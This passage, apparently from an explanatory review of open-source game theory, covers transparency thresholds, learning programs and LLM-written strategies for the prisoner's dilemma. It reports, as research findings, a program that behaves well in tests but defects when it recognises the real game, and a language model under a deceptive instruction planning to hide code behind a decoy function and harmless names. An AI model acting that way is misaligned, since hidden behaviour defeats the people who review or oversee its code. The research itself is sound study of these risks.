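| 0.9 | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

More transparency and less caution therefore both help. With α at 0.5, the programs can cooperate fully even when, by the behavioural measure, they are about as uncertain as if six programs were equally likely. With α at 0.9, they need to narrow the choice down to about two. With α at 1, they need complete certainty, because anything less leaves some probability on every program on the list, including DefectBot. These thresholds again assume that FairBot can't find the proofs it needs to cooperate with DBot and EBot. If it can, full cooperation also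 appears at some low transparency levels, disappears at higher ones and then returns.

Information about the opponent is useful only if it helps predict the opponent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Testing a program on sample opponents can therefore fail, because a player could write a program that behaves well in the tests and defects whenever it recognises the real game.

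### Programs that learn in small steps

The players discussed so far choose from a fixed set of programs. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), Todorov, ten Napel and Müller instead represent each program with numbers that a learning algorithm can adjust gradually, like the weights of a neural network. Each program's behaviour depends on its own numbers and on the opponent's.

In the simplest case, each player i chooses a single parameter θᵢ, and player 1's program cooperates with probability

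q₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, giving one half at 0 and approaching 1 for large positive numbers. Player 2's program follows the same rule with the parameters swapped. The coupling γ measures how strongly each program responds to the other player's parameter. At γ = 0, each program does not depend on that parameter.

Both players learn selfishly, by repeatedly adjusting their own parameter in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Suppose they start near θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where both programs cooperate half the time. Todorov and colleagues prove that learning then moves towards cooperation if γ is above

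(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

where T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 2/6, or 1/3. If the highest payoff is 5 instead of 4, it rises to 3/7.

The threshold of 1/3 is the condition 3s > 1 with γ in place of s. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, player 2's probability of cooperating rises by about γ times as much as player 1's. For example, raising θ₁ from 0 to 0.1 raises player 1's payoff from 2 to 2.012 if γ is 0.5, but lowers it to 1.990 if γ is 0.2.

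In simulations of four standard two-player games, Todorov and colleagues find that cooperation switches from low to high close to the predicted threshold value of γ. But the threshold describes only the direction of learning near the starting point, and programs can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium.

Suppose the coupling γ is 0.5 and the parameters can range from −3 to 3. If both players start at 0 and learn at the same rate, both parameters rise to 3. Each program then cooperates 98.9% of the time, and each player gets 2.98. Neither player gains from a small change, so learning stops. But a player who jumped to −2.5 would get 3.29, because that player's program would cooperate only 27% of the time while the other would still cooperate 85% of the time. If γ is 1.5, no jump by one player raises that player's payoff, so the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium.

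Todorov and colleagues also test programs that contain a small neural network. α measures how strongly a program responds to its own player's parameter, and β how strongly it responds to the other player's. The ratio β/α takes the place of γ. In some experiments, the players learn α and β along with their parameters. The programs reach high payoffs when α starts at 1 and β at 1.5, a ratio already above the threshold. When α and β both start at 0, the players don't reliably learn to cooperate. Near that starting point, small changes to either player's parameter have almost no effect on the moves, so the players get little indication that responding to each other would help.

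Oesterheld and colleagues run into a similar problem when they train neural networks that receive a measure of how similar they are to each other. If the networks start with random weights and take turns learning the best reply to each other, they generally end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore first train each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against randomly generated opponents. After this pretraining, the networks reach equilibria with partial cooperation.

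Both sets of experiments suggest that selfish learning can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. The successful programs already responded to their opponents in a helpful way when they started learning to play against each other.

### Programs written by language models

A language model's training data may already include many strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, so the model might not need to discover conditional cooperation from scratch. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether these models can understand strategic programs and write their own.

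The comprehension test uses 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads a program's code and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right in 87.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3 in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. When nearly all meaningful names in the code were replaced by random strings, their accuracy fell to 84.2% and 81.7%. The models made more mistakes with programs that use random numbers.

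These scores suggest that the models follow a program's logic and don't just recognise familiar names. But even the best model misjudged about one program in eight on a fairly simple question. The models didn't have to judge, for example, whether a program punishes defection, which a player would also need to know before relying on the program.

In the main experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 writes programs for both players. In each match, the programs play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the ten independent runs has ten matches, and the model revises the programs between them. Before each revision, the model receives the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The new program can also read the opponent's current code during the match.

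Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give the model one of three instructions:

- maximise its own score
- maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or exploiting the opponent
- maximise its score and use deception where it helps.

The instructions affect what kinds of programs the model writes. In a classification by another language model, GPT-4o, programs written under the cooperative instruction mostly defend themselves against the opponent's previous strategy and sometimes copy parts of it. Programs written under the deceptive instruction try to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly include code meant to mislead the opponent. Programs written to maximise their score combine defence and exploitation.

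The programs use each other's code less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also become simpler, and many end up as variants of tit-for-tat that respond to previous moves. Much of their cooperation may therefore come from repeated play, and the experiment doesn't show how often such programs would cooperate in a single round.

For these games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report average payoffs instead of cooperation rates. Programs with any of the three instructions generally earn the most against cooperative programs, which the other two types exploit only moderately. Replicator dynamics based on these payoffs have two stable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, one dominated by cooperative programs and the other by deceptive ones. Which outcome the population reaches depends on how common each type is at the start.

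The outcome is different in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. Programs that simply maximise their score take over from every starting mixture. In one of these games, the model planned to disguise a program that simulates the opponent's next move by adding a decoy function and giving the real calculations harmless names. The final program simulated the opponent but had no decoy.

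Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do report a cooperation rate for a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3. They asked the model to write programs that, unlike CliqueBot, would cooperate with similar programs and not only with exact copies. The model wrote the two players' programs independently, and each pair played 20 rounds. Over ten such games, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. At the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this rate would give a surplus share of 0.855.

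The programs defected in 58 of the 400 moves in the ten games. They cooperated in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation. By subtraction, they cooperated in only 37 of the other 94 moves, which came in the first round or after at least one program had defected. Almost all of the loss therefore came from failing to start cooperating or to recover from a defection. The model's instructions encouraged it to start cooperatively and to use tit-for-tat if in doubt, so the programs might cooperate less without this advice.
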